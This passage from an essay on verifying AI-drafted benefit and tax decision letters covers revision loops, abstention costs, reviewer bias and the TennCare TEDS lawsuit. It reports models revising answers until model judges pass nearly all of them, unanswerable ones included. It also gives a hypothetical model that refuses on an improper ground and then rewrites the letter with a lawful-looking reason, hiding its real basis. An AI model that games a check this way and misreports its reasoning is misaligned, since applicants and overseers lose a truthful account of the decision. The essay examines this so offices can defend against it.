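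For benefits, the stricter check on refusals still seems right, mainly because hardly anyone else is looking for those errors. The objections are good reasons to put a time limit on the check and to review a sample of approvals after payments have started. The office should also treat an approval for too little money as a partial refusal. If the rules give a household $190 a month and the letter awards $90, the household loses $100 a month.

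Credit is less clear, because a refused borrower can often try another lender and a bad loan can do lasting damage. But lenders already have a strong financial reason to catch bad approvals, and much less reason to catch a refusal that depended on the applicant's neighbourhood.

### Rewriting until the check passes

Having a model rewrite the letter until it passes would skip the investigation. Bayless and colleagues tested this kind of loop on their 522 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. If a checking method didn't accept an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept revising it in response to the problems that method flagged, up to ten times. Human annotators had marked 14 of the questions as unanswerable from the source document.

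| Checking method | Accepted before revision | After one revision | After up to ten | Unanswerable questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's solver-based system | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Panel of three model judges | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| One model judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |
| Model judge, second prompt | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 14 of 14 |
| Model judge, third prompt | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 14 of 14 |

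By the end, the single judges accepted almost everything. The paper counts all the revised answers to the 14 questions as errors, but some may have admitted that the document didn't settle the matter, and a judge could reasonably accept those. Even so, the judges' approval was nearly worthless as a check, because almost any text could pass after a few attempts.

The solver-based system was much less vulnerable, though not immune. The paper's figures imply that the panel of three judges rejected about two in five of the answers that the system had accepted after revision. The judges make mistakes too, so the true error rate is unknown. But any check that sometimes approves bad text will approve more of it if a model can keep trying. An office should therefore allow one automatic rewrite, or perhaps two, and then pass the letter to a person.

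Rewriting a decision letter can also hide the model's actual reason for the decision, and even a perfect rule check wouldn't prevent this. Suppose a model refused Dana because of the old note about an overpayment, and its first draft gives that reason. The program reports that the note doesn't support the decision and returns a counterexample as feedback, describing someone with the same note who qualifies with an income of $1,500. The model then writes that Dana's income of $2,300 is over the $2,000 limit. The rules require a refusal on that ground, so the new letter passes.

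The model still based its decision on the note, so the new letter is less truthful than the draft it replaced. Rewriting the letter also removed the best evidence that the model relied on an improper ground. If Dana were applying for a loan, the new letter would probably also be unlawful.

A model can safely rewrite how a letter expresses its reason. It can correct the arithmetic, add the limit, or change "twice a month" to "every two weeks" once someone has seen the payslip. If the rewrite would change the reason itself, the office should decide the case again. Either a rule engine or a caseworker who hasn't seen the note can do this, and the letter can then truthfully explain the new decision. The office should keep the first draft and find out how many other refusals the note affected.

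### When giving no answer is worth the cost

A system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Jurayj and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this on 100 tax calculations from SARA. When GPT-5 answered directly, it got 76 right and 24 wrong.

In a more cautious set-up, GPT-5 wrote two Prolog programs for each case. For the first, it translated both the statutes and the facts. For the second, it translated only the facts and used the hand-coded rules. The system gave an answer only if both programs ran and produced the same tax. Wrong answers fell from 24 to 2, but right answers also fell, from 76 to 50, and the system left the other 48 cases to a professional.

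The researchers then estimated the cost of each approach from the penalties in American tax law. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overpaid. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the amount due, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing. If the system declines to answer, the cost is $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing a return.

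| How GPT-5 worked | Right | Wrong | No answer | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| Declined every case (for comparison) | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| Two different programs had to agree | 50 | 2 | 48 | $129.60 |
| Two programs using hand-coded rules had to agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| One program using hand-coded rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

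(The paper's text attributes the $15.78 to a version that needed two matching attempts, but its table of results gives $29.28 for that version.)

Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that leaving uncertain cases to experts can greatly reduce tax penalties. That is true compared with answering directly, but good encoded rules were worth far more than declining more cases. The cheapest approach declined only five cases, and its nine wrong answers cost about $228 altogether, or $25 each. The system that made only two mistakes avoided that $228 by declining 43 more cases, at a cost of $11,610.

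The estimate for answering directly is very rough (plus or minus $288), and the formula leaves out the stress and time of dealing with a tax inquiry and assigns no cost to a small underpayment. The method is still useful because it makes an office state what its mistakes cost. Declining is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, is more than the cost of a review.

These amounts would be very different in a benefits office. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an eligible person $300 a month for six months, and a caseworker's review costs $50. The office should review any refusal with more than about a 3% chance of being wrong ($50 divided by $1,800). For GPT-5's direct tax answers, where an average mistake cost about $1,250 and a review $270, the threshold is 22%. For new applications, the office also has to add what the applicant loses by waiting to the $50.

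### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Most of these responses depend on a person noticing what is wrong, and recent experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and randomly labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought an AI had given it.

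An unfairly harsh score resembles a wrongful refusal, so this result is worrying for benefits offices. But grading leaves more room for opinion than an income limit does, and a caseworker with a payslip might be more willing than a grader to overrule the software.

In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked numbers that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' emissions reports, a task closer to checking the figures in a letter. Participants accepted more of the AI's mistakes if they had to supply the correct number whenever they flagged a wrong one. People sceptical of AI caught more mistakes. If a caseworker can agree with the software in one click but has to fill in a form to disagree, the office should expect fewer disagreements. It could let the caseworker flag a problem in one click too, and have someone else work out the correction.

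Older evidence is a little more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but they followed the advice selectively when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Clear evidence seems to help reviewers catch a wrong figure, but an office can't count on them to catch discrimination.

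Reviewers' attention also fades when a system is nearly always right. Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if a reviewer never finds anything wrong, "your brain will tune out". A checker that mostly raises false alarms probably has a similar effect, which is another reason to send reviewers the contradictions first. To test whether the review works, an office can also slip in some letters with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch.

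Reviewers also need to see the right evidence. In May 2023 TennCare told the family of Patrick Guyton, who has disabilities, that his coverage would soon end. An employee had looked for a marker showing that he belonged to a protected category, but it wasn't in the "normal place" on the screen. His mother wrote on the returned form that he qualified and attached his approved care plan, but TennCare still failed to recognise that he was eligible.

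A better screen would have shown that the marker was missing, which doesn't mean he didn't qualify, and put his mother's form next to the software's conclusion. For the couple's letter, a reviewer should see the sentence in question, the payslip it relies on, the income limit with its dates, and any counterexample from the solver. It would probably help to ask "How often are they paid?" before showing what the model decided.

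Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm, later co-wrote the report *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), which calls for people to be involved in a benefits system from the design stage onwards. Digital Government Hub lists adequate resources, transparent interfaces and structured feedback among the report's recommendations. Feedback matters because a caseworker who fixes one letter without reporting the cause leaves the fault in place for everyone else.

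### TennCare: a fault that affected thousands

TennCare covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it introduced TEDS, a system built by Deloitte that applies encoded rules to decide who is eligible and assembles letters from if-then statements. In 2020, thirty-five children and adults brought a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, on behalf of people who had lost coverage. After a trial, the court ruled in August 2024 that TennCare had violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

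Many of the mistakes involved people who had once received Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit for disabled and older people. Several Medicaid categories protect these people and ignore some of their other income. Michael Hill belonged in one for adults who became disabled before they were 22. When TennCare moved his data into TEDS, it put him in a different category, which ignored less of his income. TEDS then calculated that he was over the limit and began to end his coverage. A rule check using the same data would have confirmed this reason for ending it, because his income was over the limit for the category in his file.

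TennCare argued that TEDS was designed to consider every category, and that the mistakes came from workers, inaccurate data or other defects. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee rejected this argument because TennCare was responsible for the errors of its software and staff. An office has to find the cause of a mistake to know what to fix, but it still has a duty to the person affected when the cause is a data file or a contractor.

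TennCare was slow to fix the faults, taking more than a year after the launch to start asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that someone had stopped receiving Supplemental Security Income. It didn't properly load the markers for two of the categories until April 2023, or add a question about past receipt of the benefit to its forms until that September. As with Robodebt, the letters kept going out after officials knew about the fault. In them, TennCare claimed to have looked at people "for different kinds of coverage", which the court found untrue for categories that TEDS couldn't reliably assess. Until December 2022, the letters' only legal citation for the decision was to a 95-page set of rules, so recipients had little chance of spotting the mistake.

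TennCare also relied on the people affected to find some of its errors. During the move to TEDS, it put some people in the wrong household and had no way of knowing which ones, so it left them to appeal or reapply. DiJuana Davis was one of them. TennCare had merged her family with another that had the same case number and sent her letters to the wrong address. When she phoned, she learned that her coverage was gone.

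TennCare should have treated its appeals as a warning. From March 2019 to October 2022, it received 88,604 timely appeals over ended or reassessed coverage and resolved 74,629 of them (84%) in the person's favour without a hearing. This doesn't mean 84% of all its terminations were wrong, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and some may have won by sending in a missing document. But when an office resolves such a large share of appeals in the person's favour, it should look for a common cause and check the cases of people who didn't appeal.

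After finding such a fault, the office should first stop ending benefits on the basis of the faulty rule or data. It should then identify everyone the fault may have affected, restore their benefits while it reassesses them, and pay any past benefits it owes. The plaintiffs asked for much of this, including renewed coverage for every class member who had lost it, until TennCare could properly show that they were ineligible. They also wanted a notice telling people how to claim past benefits.

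An encoded rule base can make the search much quicker. If the office has stored the facts and the version of the rules used in each case, it can repair the rule, rerun every case in an afternoon and list the results that change. But a rerun would have repeated the error in Michael Hill's case, because the error was in his stored data. TennCare needed records from outside TEDS, such as the Social Security Administration's. People like Davis are even harder to reach, because a letter to the address on file would go to the wrong house.

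The court did not order any of this relief when it ruled. It first sent the parties to mediation, with a hearing on relief to follow if that failed, according to Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. In September 2024 the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal. The Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs, still described the case as ongoing after August 2025, more than six years after TEDS went live. The judge acknowledged that TEDS works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people, but for the rest, the lawsuit has been a very slow way to get the database corrected.

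### Responses, records and notices

An office could turn all this into a standing procedure. The last row covers letters that the program could neither confirm nor contradict.

| Cause | Response | Records to keep | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rationale | Correct the wording; if the real ground was improper, decide again | Every draft, the check's results and the log of the decision | The person, in the corrected letter; the team that runs the model |
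| Wrong decision | Have someone with authority reverse it and pay any arrears | Both decisions, with the name and reasons of whoever reversed the first | The person, immediately, including anyone who has already had the wrong letter |
| Wrong or missing facts | Correct the file or ask for the document, then rerun the decision | The old and new values and the source of each | The person, who may dispute the correction; any other office that uses the data |
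| Translation error | Translate again, reword the unclear phrase and release the letter | The phrase and both translations, as a future test case | The team that runs the checker; the person, if the hold delayed a payment |
| Encoding error | Stop relying on the rule, repair it and rerun past cases, including those that passed | Both versions of the rule, their dates and a list of affected cases | Everyone whose result changes; caseworkers; the office's lawyers |
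| Outdated rule | Apply the version for the period of the case, then rerun other cases from around the change | The dates of each version and the one used in each case | Everyone whose result changes; whoever updates the rules |
| Open-textured term | Refer it to a caseworker with authority to decide | The provision, the facts, and the caseworker's name and reasons | The person, with the judgement explained in the letter |
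| Nothing proved | Refer it to a caseworker, with a deadline | What the program couldn't establish, and how the caseworker settled it | The person, if the office needs a document or will miss a deadline |
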